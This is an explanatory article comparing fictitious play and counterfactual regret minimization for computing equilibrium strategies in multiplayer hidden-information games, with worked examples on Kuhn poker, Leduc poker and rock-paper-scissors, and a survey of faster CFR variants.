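# Counterfactual regret minimization and fictitious play in multiplayer games with hidden information

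## Equilibrium in games with hidden information and more than two players

Fictitious play (FP) and counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) are the two standard algorithms for computing strategies in games where players hide information, as poker players hide their cards. Both use self-play, in which a program plays every seat, adjusts each seat's strategy round after round, and reports each seat's average strategy. George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951, and Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published CFR in 2007. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, the average strategies of both algorithms provably approach a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by switching alone. Neither algorithm has such a proof for games with three or more players, and researchers disagree about which one does better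 in them.

Noam Brown and colleagues, who introduced a neural-network version of CFR in 2019, wrote that fictitious play "in practice converges slower". In *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Ganzfried (2020) objected that their evidence came from specific neural programs playing two-player poker, and may not apply to other versions of the algorithms or to games with more players. In his own experiments on small random games with three to five players, fictitious play mostly did better. However, Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used CFR to build the first superhuman program for multiplayer poker.

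The two sides are partly measuring different things. Ganzfried measured how close each algorithm's output is to an equilibrium, while a poker match measures who wins the chips. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy close to equilibrium is also hard to beat. With three players this doesn't follow, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Game trees, information sets and strategies

Game theorists represent a game played move by move as a tree. Each node where play continues belongs to a player or to chance, which deals the cards. The branches are the available actions, and each leaf lists each player's winnings or losses. To represent hidden information, game theorists group the nodes that a player cannot tell apart into an information set. A poker player who holds a queen and has seen one check and one bet is in the same information set whatever cards the others hold, so the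 player must use the same action probabilities at every node in it. The standard theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did earlier.

A pure strategy fixes one action at every information set. Poker players need to randomise, because a player who bets only with strong cards reveals them by betting. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one before the game and follows it throughout. A behavioural strategy has separate action probabilities at each information set, and the player draws an action only on reaching that set. With perfect recall, the two are equivalent. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) converts a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by giving each pure strategy a probability equal to the product of the behavioural probabilities of all the choices it contains.

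A player with 16 information sets and two actions at each has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ pure strategies, but 16 probabilities are enough to specify any behavioural strategy. Algorithms for large games therefore work with probabilities at information sets instead of listing pure strategies.

### How to measure the distance from equilibrium

A strategy profile $\sigma$ consists of one strategy for each player. Write $\sigma_i$ for player $i$'s part, $\sigma_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $u_i(\sigma)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff. A best response is a strategy that earns player $i$ the most while the others stay fixed, so the most that player $i$ can gain by deviating alone is

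$$\varepsilon_i(\sigma) = \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma).$$

The equilibrium gap $\varepsilon$ is the largest of these gains over all players, and NashConv is their sum. Both are zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

*Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (Abou Risk and Szafron, 2010) describes a coin game in which three players put in one chip each and secretly choose heads or tails. If all three match, they take their chips back. If exactly two match, those two recover their chips and split the loser's. Suppose players 1 and 2 always choose heads and player 3 flips a fair coin. Player 3 loses a chip half the time and breaks even otherwise, so player 3 earns $-\tfrac12$ on average, and players 1 and 2 earn $+\tfrac14$ each.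 By always choosing heads, player 3 would earn 0, a gain of $\tfrac12$. If player 1 switched to tails, player 1 would lose a chip when player 3 chose heads and win half a chip otherwise, for an average of $-\tfrac14$. Players 1 and 2 therefore gain nothing by switching. The most any player can gain is $\tfrac12$, so $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$.

NashConv is also $\tfrac12$ here, but it usually differs from $\varepsilon$. A third term, "exploitability", has no single meaning in games with more than two players. In two-player zero-sum games, a strategy's exploitability is how far it falls short of its equilibrium payoff against the most damaging opponent, and a profile's is usually half of NashConv. For more players, *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) uses the term for the largest gain, which is $\varepsilon$,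 while *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the average gain per player. Abou Risk and Szafron also averaged, but called the result $\varepsilon$. When they ran CFR on three-player Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, the players could gain 0.00015, 0.00046 and 0.00446 chips per hand by deviating. For that profile, the largest gain is 0.0045, the sum is 0.0051 and the average is 0.0017. With three players the conventions can differ by a factor of three, which is enough to reverse a comparison between two papers.

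All these measures require a best response for each player. Once the other players' strategies are fixed, their moves can be treated as chance events, which leaves a one-person decision problem. Solving it exactly means going through the whole game tree, so Li and colleagues, who measured every gap exactly, had to keep to games with fewer than 350,000 information sets. Three-player limit Texas hold 'em has about $5 \times 10^{17}$ information sets, and Abou Risk and Szafron judged the calculation infeasible even in a simplified version that grouped similar hands together.

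### What two players have and three players lack

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that two-player zero-sum games have a value $v$. Player 1 has a strategy that secures an average payoff of at least $v$ whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to at most $v$ on average whatever player 1 does. Every equilibrium strategy gives its player this guarantee.

It follows that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often cannot lose on average to any opponent. The players also do not need to choose the same equilibrium. If player 1 uses a strategy from one equilibrium and player 2 uses a strategy from another, player 1 still gets exactly $v$ and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the combination is itself an equilibrium.

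An equilibrium strategy protects you in a two-player zero-sum game because your opponent can lower your payoff only by raising its own, and at equilibrium it cannot do that by changing its strategy. With a third player, this argument fails for two separate reasons.

First, two opponents can change strategy at once, while the definition covers only players who deviate alone. In the coin game, three fair coins form an equilibrium with payoff 0 for everyone. If players 1 and 2 both switch to "always heads", player 3 loses half a chip per round, as worked out above, while still playing an equilibrium strategy. Neither player 1 nor player 2 would have gained by switching alone.

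A single opponent can also lower your winnings without lowering its own, and the third player gains what you lose. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found infinitely many equilibria of that game in which player 2 does this. Player 2 can bet with its two weakest cards anywhere from never to a quarter of the time. Betting them more often moves up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3, while player 2's own average stays at $-1/48$. Every one of these profiles is an equilibrium, so player 1 cannot win the money back by changing its strategy.

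Strategies from different equilibria also need not form an equilibrium when combined. In the coin game, "everyone chooses heads" and "everyone chooses tails" are both equilibria, because a player who deviates alone loses a chip. If players 1 and 2 follow the first and player 3 follows the second, player 3 loses a chip every round.

Szafron and colleagues give a subtler case in Kuhn poker. Player 2 bluffs a quarter of the time with the lowest card and never with the second-lowest, which is right if player 3 bluffs with the lowest card. But player 3 follows a different equilibrium and bluffs with the second-lowest. Player 2 then averages $-1/32$ of a chip per hand, whereas any equilibrium in the family would have given it $-1/48$. The combined strategies are not an equilibrium, because player 2 could gain 1/96 of a chip per hand by switching. That is more than twice the most any player could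 gain by deviating from CFR's solution of the same game, so a player can lose more by picking the wrong equilibrium than by playing slightly off one.

Poker is still zero-sum with three players, but this doesn't prevent players from choosing incompatible equilibrium strategies. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, point out that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose payoff offsets theirs. In their example, a couple choosing between opera and football earn 3 and 2 if both go to the opera, 2 and 3 if both go to the football, and nothing if they go to different places. The dummy gets $-5$ whenever the couple meet, so payoffs always sum to zero. The couple can still end up in different places if each follows a different equilibrium.

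Finding an equilibrium is also harder with more than two players. A linear program can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of the tree. For games with three or more players, and for two-player games that are not zero-sum, the problem is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD. These are search problems in which a solution certainly exists but nobody knows how to find one efficiently in general. Most researchers doubt that a fast method exists, so it would be very surprising if a simple procedure like FP or CFR quickly found equilibria in all multiplayer games. In these games, CFR's play approaches a looser kind of equilibrium called a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over joint play from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed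 strategy. However, PPAD-hardness describes the worst case, and particular games can be easy. For example, exact solvers now handle three-player Kuhn poker in seconds.

### Kuhn poker and Leduc poker

Most of the exact measurements for three players come from two toy versions of poker. Abou Risk and Szafron extended both from two players to three so they could test ideas quickly, since a CFR run on real hold 'em took weeks.

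Three-player Kuhn poker uses a four-card deck of jack, queen, king and ace (some papers start at the ten, or number the cards 1 to 4). Each player antes one chip and gets one private card. There is one betting round, with no raises. Starting with player 1, each player may check, adding no chips, or bet one chip. After a bet, each of the others either calls by putting in one chip or folds and gives up the hand. The highest card among the players who have not folded wins the pot. For example, if the players hold queen, king and ace in that order, the first two check, player 3 bets, player 1 folds and player 2 calls, then player 3 wins a pot of five chips, for a profit of three.

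In *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) counts 601 nodes in the whole tree: one for the deal, 288 decisions and 312 endings. Each player holds one of four cards and can face four betting situations, such as an opponent's bet that the other opponent has called. That gives 16 information sets per player and 48 in all. Each offers two actions, so 48 probabilities describe a complete profile. Some are obvious, since nobody should ever call with the lowest card or fold the highest. Szafron and colleagues show that this kind of reasoning determines 21 of the 48.

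The rest are harder to work out, because equilibrium play includes bluffing with weak cards and sometimes checking strong ones. If a player bet only with an ace or a king, the others would call only with the ace, and then betting the king would never be profitable. The game is also easy to enlarge. It has $12d$ information sets with $d$ cards in the deck, and researchers use the five-card and six-card versions when the four-card version is too easy.

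Leduc poker adds a second betting round, a shared card, raises and ties to Kuhn poker. Abou Risk and Szafron's three-player version has eight cards, four ranks in two suits. Each player antes one chip and receives one private card. After the first betting round, the dealer turns up one community card, and a second round follows. Bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, and each round allows at most one bet and one raise. At showdown, a player whose card pairs the community card wins. Otherwise the highest card wins, and tied players split the pot.

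Li and colleagues count 936 information sets in their two-player Leduc game and 25,800 in their three-player one, more than 500 times as many as in Kuhn poker. The rules of Leduc vary between papers, though. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020) uses a deck with three cards of each rank, so gaps measured on "three-player Leduc" are comparable only when the decks match.

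### Equilibrium quality and playing strength

The equilibrium gap of a strategy profile measures how much one player could gain by deviating while the others keep to their strategies. In a three-player game, however, each player controls only one of the three strategies, and the opponents may not play the other two. MacQueen and Wright (2023) note in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that a program that reaches equilibrium through self-play in a two-player constant-sum game will do well against any later opponent, but that no such guarantee exists for multiplayer games in general.

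Equilibrium strategies may still do well in practice. Ganzfried and colleagues entered an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker against ten programs that students had written for a class, using neural networks, hand-written rules, CFR and models of the opponents. It finished first, with about 281,000 chips to the runner-up's 254,000. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single small game and one class's programs. The field was also very uneven (the weakest program lost over 950,000 chips), so part of the ranking reflects how much each program won from the weak players, which the equilibrium gap does not measure.

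A strategy's results can depend heavily on its opponents, as they did in two hold 'em tournaments that Abou Risk and Szafron ran. One of their CFR programs, PR2, played the same strategy in both. In each betting round, it classified its hand only as above or below average. In the tournament that included three dummy programs, which ignored their cards, PR2 came first by a wide margin, winning 530 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. In the other tournament, which had no dummies, it came sixth out of seven and lost 47 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

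Abou Risk and Szafron remark that even if they could have computed a best response for hold 'em, it would not have shown how strong a program was against two arbitrary opponents. They instead evaluated their programs over millions of hands. Two of the programs, both built with CFR, took first and second place in the three-player events of the 2009 Computer Poker Competition, although nobody knew how far either was from equilibrium.

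## How fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization work

Both algorithms are easiest to follow in a matrix game, where all the players choose once, at the same time, and a table of payoffs describes the game completely. They are more complicated for poker, because players take turns and hide their cards, but the rules for changing strategy from one round to the next are the same.

### Fictitious play in a matrix game

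In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the others' average strategies so far. Write $\bar\sigma_i^t$ for player $i$'s average strategy after $t$ rounds and $b_i^{t+1}$ for a best response to everyone else's averages. Then

$$\bar\sigma_i^{t+1} = \frac{t}{t+1}\,\bar\sigma_i^t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,b_i^{t+1}.$$

In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) describe fictitious play as a running average that moves toward the latest best response in ever smaller steps. At least one best response is always a single action, so a program can choose one action per round and needs only a rule for breaking ties.

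In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets $-1$. If an opponent has played rock, paper and scissors with average frequencies $(r, p, s)$, then Rock earns $s-p$ against that average, Paper earns $r-s$ and Scissors earns $p-r$. If both players start with Rock and break ties in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors, they make the same move as each other in every round because the game is symmetric.

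After round 1 the average is all Rock, so both players switch to Paper. After round 2 the average is half Rock and half Paper. Against that, Paper earns $\tfrac12$, Scissors earns 0 and Rock earns $-\tfrac12$, so both play Paper again. After round 3, Paper and Scissors each earn $\tfrac13$, and the tie rule selects Paper for round 4. Both players then play Scissors in rounds 5 to 9, Rock in rounds 10 to 16 and Paper in rounds 17 to 25.

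The runs last 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 rounds, and they keep getting longer. The equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, but neither player ever mixes within a round. Only the average approaches equilibrium, and it does so slowly. After 100 rounds the average is $(0.40, 0.27, 0.33)$, and a player could gain 0.07 per round by switching to Paper. Cloud, Wang and Kerr, in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, plot this path as a spiral toward the equilibrium.

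### Regret matching

CFR uses a different rule, called regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. The regret for an action is how much more a player would have earned with that action than with the one they chose. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives an example in which you play Rock, your opponent plays Paper, and you lose a dollar. Paper would have earned 0 and Scissors 1, so your regret is 1 for Paper and 2 for Scissors. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to its regret, so next time you play Paper with probability $\tfrac13$ and Scissors with probability $\tfrac23$.

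Over many rounds, the regrets add up. Player $i$'s cumulative regret for action $a$ is

$$R_i^t(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[u_i(a, \sigma_{-i}^k) - u_i(\sigma^k)\right],$$

where $\sigma^k$ is the profile that the players used in round $k$. The next strategy is

$$\sigma_i^{t+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_i^t(a), 0)}{\sum_{a'} \max(R_i^t(a'), 0)}.$$

If no action has positive regret, the player chooses uniformly at random.

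The table below shows both algorithms on rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting at Rock. Each row gives the strategy for that round, then the totals for Rock, Paper and Scissors after the round. Regrets use exact expected payoffs.

| Round | Fictitious play | Totals after the round | Regret matching | Regrets after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | $(0, 1, -1)$ | Rock | $(0, 1, -1)$ |
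| 2 | Paper | $(-1, 1, 0)$ | Paper | $(-1, 1, 0)$ |
| 3 | Paper | $(-2, 1, 1)$ | Paper | $(-2, 1, 1)$ |
| 4 | Paper | $(-3, 1, 2)$ | $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $(-2, \tfrac12, \tfrac32)$ |
| 5 | Scissors | $(-2, 0, 2)$ | $(0, \tfrac14, \tfrac34)$ | $(-\tfrac32, -\tfrac14, \tfrac74)$ |
| 6 | Scissors | $(-1, -1, 2)$ | Scissors | $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac54, \tfrac74)$ |
| 7 | Scissors | $(0, -2, 2)$ | Scissors | $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac94, \tfrac74)$ |

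In fictitious play, an action's total is what it would have earned against everything the opponent has played. These totals are also regrets, because two players who use the same strategy earn 0 on average. Both algorithms therefore compute the same kind of total, but fictitious play puts all the probability on the action with the highest total, while regret matching divides it among all the actions with positive totals.

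The two methods first differ in round 4, when Paper and Scissors both have a total of 1. Fictitious play has to break the tie, while regret matching plays each half the time and then shifts gradually toward Scissors. After five rounds, regret matching's average is $(0.20, 0.55, 0.25)$, with an equilibrium gap of 0.35, and fictitious play's is $(0.20, 0.60, 0.20)$, with a gap of 0.40. Regret matching's current strategy doesn't settle either. It mixes Rock and Scissors in round 8 and keeps moving around the equilibrium. In CFR, the average strategy converges but the last one need not, a point that Neller and Lanctot warn people often misunderstand.

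In any two-player matrix game, fictitious play chooses the action with the largest regret for its own past play, because computing regret subtracts the same amount, the player's actual earnings, from every action's total. This can fail with three players. In the coin game from the previous section, a player who mismatches two others loses a chip to them. Suppose players 2 and 3 both choose heads in round 1 and both choose tails in round 2, so each averages half heads and half tails. Fictitious play combines these averages as if the two players flipped separate coins, which gives "always heads" an average payoff of 0 for player 1. But players 2 and 3 matched both times, so "always heads" would have earned 0 in round 1 and lost a chip in round 2. Regret matching uses the average of these actual results, $-\tfrac12$.

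Fictitious play responds to each other player's average strategy separately, while regret matching responds to their joint play. With three or more players, different actions can therefore be best under the two algorithms, even with the same history of play.

### Fictitious play on a game tree

Poker has too many pure strategies for a program to run fictitious play on it as a matrix game. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, showed how to get the same result while storing only action probabilities at information sets. Each iteration of their method, extensive-form fictitious play (XFP), computes a best response for every player and then updates the players' average strategies.

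A program computes player $i$'s best response to everyone else's average strategies by working backward from the end of the game. It starts with the information sets where player $i$ acts last. For each action at an information set, it multiplies the action's payoff at each node by the probability that chance and the other players lead to that node, then adds up the results. It keeps the action with the highest total. Then it moves up to player $i$'s earlier decisions, using the choices it has already made for the later ones, until it reaches the root.

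Averaging the action probabilities separately at each information set gives the wrong average strategy. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker has used two plans. In the first, player 1 checks and calls if someone then bets. In the second, player 1 bets at once, but would have folded to a bet after checking. A player who picks one of these plans at random checks half the time and always calls a bet after checking. The separately averaged strategy also checks half the time, but then calls a bet only half the time. As a result, it checks and then folds in a quarter of the hands where someone would bet after a check, which neither plan ever does.

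The second plan never reaches the later decision, so its choice there should not count. XFP therefore weights each strategy at an information set by the probability that the player's own actions lead there. Write $x_i^t(I)$ for that probability under the current average strategy, $y_i^{t+1}(I)$ for the same probability under the new best response, and $\alpha = 1/(t+1)$ for the usual step size. The update at information set $I$ is

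$$\bar\sigma_i^{t+1}(I) = \bar\sigma_i^t(I) + \frac{\alpha\, y_i^{t+1}(I)}{(1-\alpha)\,x_i^t(I) + \alpha\, y_i^{t+1}(I)}\left(b_i^{t+1}(I) - \bar\sigma_i^t(I)\right).$$

If the best response never reaches $I$, the fraction is zero and the average strategy at $I$ stays the same. If the best response reaches $I$ and the old average rarely did, the step is large. For example, if the average over nine rounds reaches $I$ a fifth of the time and the tenth best response always does, the fraction is $0.1/(0.18 + 0.1)$, or about 0.36, compared with 0.1 under naive averaging.

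Heinrich and colleagues tested both versions on two-player Leduc poker, running each for 400,000 iterations and repeating the experiment five times. The naive version, which goes back to a 1996 paper by Ebbe Hendon and colleagues, behaved erratically, and every XFP run ended much closer to equilibrium.

However, the naive version may still converge eventually. Schulze (2023), in *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm*, also averages separately at each information set, but replaces the best response with a "best decision", the action that earns the most if the player keeps to their current strategy afterward instead of playing optimally for the rest of the hand. He gives a convergence proof for two-player zero-sum games and says that it also works with ordinary best responses. This seems to conflict with the erratic Leduc runs, although a slow or noisy process can still converge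 in the long run. In his experiments on a two-player poker model with 100 possible hands, his method, XFP and CFR had errors of similar size. This is only one small game, so the weighted update remains the safer choice.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

CFR applies regret matching separately at every information set. To do this, it needs a regret for each decision, although the payoffs arrive only at the end of the hand. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, solved this problem with the counterfactual value. For player $i$, information set $I$ and action $a$, it is

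$$v_i^\sigma(I, a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)\; u_i^\sigma(h, a).$$

Here $h$ runs over the nodes in $I$, and $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)$ is the probability that chance and the other players lead to $h$. The term $u_i^\sigma(h, a)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff if they take action $a$ at $h$ and everyone follows $\sigma$ from then on. The formula leaves out the probability that player $i$'s own earlier actions lead to $I$, as if player $i$ had played to reach it. If it included that probability, a player whose strategy never reached $I$ would never learn how to play there.

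The counterfactual regret for an action is its counterfactual value minus the value of the player's current mixture at that information set:

$$r_i^t(I, a) = v_i^{\sigma^t}(I, a) - \sum_{a'} \sigma_i^t(I, a')\, v_i^{\sigma^t}(I, a').$$

CFR adds up the counterfactual regrets over the iterations and applies regret matching to the totals. This works because, as Zinkevich and colleagues proved, a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets at that player's information sets. Reducing the regret at each information set separately therefore lowers the bound on the player's regret for the whole game.

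A program does all of this in one recursive pass through the tree. On the way down, it tracks the probability that each player's actions, and chance, lead to the current node. At the end of a hand it reads the payoff, and on the way back up it combines the payoffs into values for each action. At each decision it adds to two tables, one for cumulative regrets and one for the running sum of strategies. It computes the average strategy from the second table at the end.

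In the first iteration of CFR on three-player Kuhn poker, for example, everyone chooses each action half the time. Player 1 holds the king in six possible deals, each with probability $\tfrac1{24}$, because players 2 and 3 hold two of the remaining three cards (jack, queen and ace).

Suppose player 1 checks, player 2 bets and player 3 folds. The opponents take these actions with probability $\tfrac14$, so each of the six nodes in this information set has weight $\tfrac1{96}$. If player 1 folds, they lose their one-chip ante in all six deals, for a counterfactual value of $-\tfrac6{96}$. If they call, they lose two chips in the two deals where player 2 has the ace and win three chips in the other four, for a value of $\tfrac{12-4}{96} = \tfrac8{96}$. The current half-and-half mixture is worth $\tfrac1{96}$, so the regret is $\tfrac7{96}$ for calling and $-\tfrac7{96}$ for folding.

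The other decisions work the same way. The following table shows all four of player 1's information sets with the king, in units of $\tfrac1{96}$ of a chip.

| What has happened | Value of check or fold | Value of bet or call | Regret for bet or call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $-3$ | 28 | 15.5 |
| Player 1 checked, player 2 bet, player 3 folded | $-6$ | 8 | 7 |
| Player 1 checked, player 2 bet, player 3 called | $-6$ | 0 | 3 |
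| Players 1 and 2 checked, player 3 bet | $-6$ | 4 | 5 |

The value of checking at the start, $-3$, is the sum of the values of everything that can follow a check. The three later information sets are worth 1, $-3$ and $-1$ under the current mixture. The outcome where all three players check is worth 0, because player 1 wins two chips in the two deals without an ace and loses one in the other four. Betting is worth more because random opponents fold half the time and often call with worse cards.

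All four regrets for betting or calling are positive, so on the second iteration player 1 always bets the king. Player 1 now never reaches the other three information sets in the table. Their regrets still change on every iteration, because the counterfactual weights leave out player 1's own actions. But their average strategies don't change, because CFR weights iteration $t$'s contribution to the average by $w_t$, the probability that the player's own actions in that iteration lead to $I$:

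$$\bar\sigma_i^T(I, a) = \frac{w_1\,\sigma_i^1(I, a) + w_2\,\sigma_i^2(I, a) + \dots + w_T\,\sigma_i^T(I, a)}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_T}.$$

XFP makes the same correction for the same reason. At each information set, CFR therefore weights the regrets by the probability that the opponents and chance lead there, and the average strategy by the probability that the player's own actions lead there.

Fictitious play starting from the same uniform strategies would also bet the king, but its best response assumes that player 1 will play optimally after checking. Calling is better than folding at all three later information sets, so checking is worth $8 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 12$, still in units of $\tfrac1{96}$, instead of the $-3$ in CFR's calculation. Betting is worth 28 in both calculations, so the best response is to bet, and the average probability of betting rises from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac34$. In a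 closer decision, the two methods could lead to different actions.

### Time and memory per iteration

One iteration takes about the same amount of computation in both algorithms. Vanilla CFR, the original 2007 version, visits every node of the tree. XFP also goes through the tree to find best responses, then makes a quicker pass over the information sets to update the averages. Heinrich and colleagues note that the computation required by both methods grows in proportion to the number of game states. Schulze found that both spend most of their time computing the values of actions, so the extra work for regrets or best responses makes little difference.

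Memory depends on the number of information sets, which is often far smaller than the number of nodes. Zinkevich and colleagues made two-player limit hold'em manageable by grouping similar hands, which left $1.65 \times 10^{12}$ game states but only $5.73 \times 10^7$ information sets, or about 29,000 states per information set. Going through the whole tree on every iteration was still too slow, so they sampled the cards.

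CFR stores two numbers for each action at each information set, one for the regret and one for the average strategy. Three-player Kuhn poker has 48 information sets with two actions each, so CFR stores 192 numbers. XFP stores only the average strategy, which takes 96 numbers, plus one best-response action per information set that it can discard after each update. XFP therefore needs roughly half the memory, which could matter in a game that barely fits on a machine. However, Schulze found that rounding errors in XFP built up until the probabilities at an information set no longer added to 1, and the measured exploitability sometimes came out negative. Rescaling the probabilities on every iteration fixed this.

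### Faster versions of CFR

Researchers have sped up CFR mostly by changing how it adds up the regrets and averages the strategies. The pass through the tree stays the same, so a version that converges faster usually takes no more computation per iteration. Nearly all the evidence comes from two-player zero-sum games, and the versions may rank differently in games with three players.

The most influential of these is CFR+, by Oskari Tammelin, whom *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes as a hobbyist scientist. In Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, the main change is to reset negative regrets to zero after every iteration:

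$$R^t(I, a) = \max\left(R^{t-1}(I, a) + r^t(I, a),\, 0\right).$$

The rock-paper-scissors table shows why this helps. Under ordinary regret matching, Rock's regret falls to $-2$ after round 3. Rock is already the best reply to the mixture in round 5, but its regret doesn't become positive until after round 7, because later gains must first cancel the negative total. With the floor at zero, and both players still updating at the same time, the strategies in rounds 3, 4 and 5 are $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, $(0, \tfrac14, \tfrac34)$ and $(\tfrac29, 0, \tfrac79)$, so Rock is played again in round 5 instead of round 8.

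CFR+ also updates the players one after another, so that each responds to the others' latest strategies, and it gives later iterations more weight in the average strategy. In the simplest scheme, iteration $t$ has weight $t$. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* notes that researchers have proved this weighting sound for CFR+, but the proof does not apply to plain CFR.

Tammelin compared CFR+ with vanilla CFR on one-card poker with various deck sizes and on part of a no-limit hold'em hand. CFR+ needed less than a tenth as many iterations to reach the same exploitability. His vanilla CFR also updated the players in turn, so the comparison is fair. Flooring regrets at zero also leaves many of them at exactly that value, which makes the table easier to compress. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em.

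CFR+ does badly when a game contains mistakes that lose a very large amount. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives the example of a player who chooses between payoffs of 0, 1 and $-1{,}000{,}000$. On the first iteration the player picks each with equal probability and averages about $-333{,}333$, so the first two actions get regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. Because these are almost equal, the player then chooses each of the two about half the time. The gap between the regrets grows by only 1 per iteration, so CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to settle on the second action.

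Linear CFR fixes this by weighting iteration $t$ by $t$ in both the regrets and the average, so later iterations outweigh early mistakes. It takes only 970 iterations, because the gap now grows by 2, then 3, then 4, and $1 + 2 + \dots + 970$ is about 471,000.

Discounted CFR generalises this idea. On every iteration, it multiplies positive regrets by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$, negative regrets by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$ and past contributions to the average by $(t/(t+1))^\gamma$. Linear CFR is the case where all three parameters equal 1. CFR+ is an extreme case that keeps positive regrets in full and erases negative ones. After preliminary experiments, Brown and Sandholm recommended $\alpha = \tfrac32$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 2$. Setting $\beta = 0$ halves negative regrets on every iteration.

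They tested these versions on four endgames from two-player no-limit hold'em and on a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. Discounted CFR matched or beat CFR+ in all five games. It was usually better by a factor of two or three, but about equal in Goofspiel. Linear CFR did best where players could lose far more than the pot already contained, as in the costly-mistake example, and did poorly in Goofspiel, so the best choice depends on the game. Weighting the regrets linearly and also setting a floor at zero was worse than either change alone.

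Predictive CFR+ takes a different approach. Because the players' strategies usually change slowly, the regrets from one iteration are a good guess for the next. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, therefore choose the next strategy by regret matching on

$$\tilde R^{t+1}(I, a) = \max\left(R^t(I, a) + r^t(I, a),\, 0\right),$$

which counts the latest regret a second time. The extra copy affects only the choice of strategy. Once the real regret arrives, the algorithm adds it to $R^t$ and drops the guess.

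Farina and colleagues compared it with CFR+, linear CFR and discounted CFR on 18 two-player zero-sum games. It was the fastest on all but two of them, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. Discounted CFR was faster on those two, both of which were poker games. Brown and Sandholm had earlier tried counting the last iteration twice in their own algorithms. This helped linear CFR in the two hold'em endgames where mistakes lose the most, hurt it in the other two, and made discounted CFR worse in all four. Poker is the field's usual benchmark, but it seems to be a poor guide to which version is fastest in other games.

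*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for all of these in one notation, which makes it easy to see how little they differ. The versions below use the parameters and averaging weights described above. $R^t$ is the regret table after iteration $t$, and $r^t$ is the regret from iteration $t$ alone.

| Algorithm | Regret table $R^t$ | Weight of iteration $t$ in the average |
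|---|---|---|
| Vanilla CFR | $R^{t-1} + r^t$ | 1 |
| CFR+ | $\max(R^{t-1} + r^t, 0)$ | $t$ |
| Linear CFR | $R^{t-1} + t\,r^t$ | $t$ |
| Discounted CFR, positive $R^{t-1}$ | $\frac{(t-1)^{3/2}}{(t-1)^{3/2}+1}R^{t-1} + r^t$ | $t^2$ |
| Discounted CFR, negative $R^{t-1}$ | $\tfrac12 R^{t-1} + r^t$ | $t^2$ |
| Predictive CFR+ | $\max(R^{t-1} + r^t, 0)$, with a guess added before choosing the strategy | $t^2$ |

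A later algorithm, PDCFR+, combines discounting with prediction, and Xu and colleagues report that it converges faster in games other than poker.

### Faster versions of fictitious play

Fictitious play is slow on rock-paper-scissors because the players keep repeating an action long after it has stopped helping. Cloud and colleagues reduce this with anticipatory fictitious play. In each round, every player computes the best response to the opponent's average strategy, as usual. The algorithm then provisionally adds these responses to the averages, and each player computes a best response to the opponent's provisional average. Only this second response counts toward the real average.

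If the players start from Rock and use the same tie rule, this version gives Rock, Paper, Paper, Scissors, Scissors, Rock. It first differs from ordinary fictitious play in round 4. By then the players have played Rock once and Paper twice, and the ordinary best response is Paper, by the tie rule. Provisionally adding one more Paper makes Scissors the best response, so both players switch a round earlier. After six rounds they have played each action twice, so their average strategy is exactly the equilibrium. The average drifts away again in round 7, but it stays much closer to the equilibrium than in the ordinary version.

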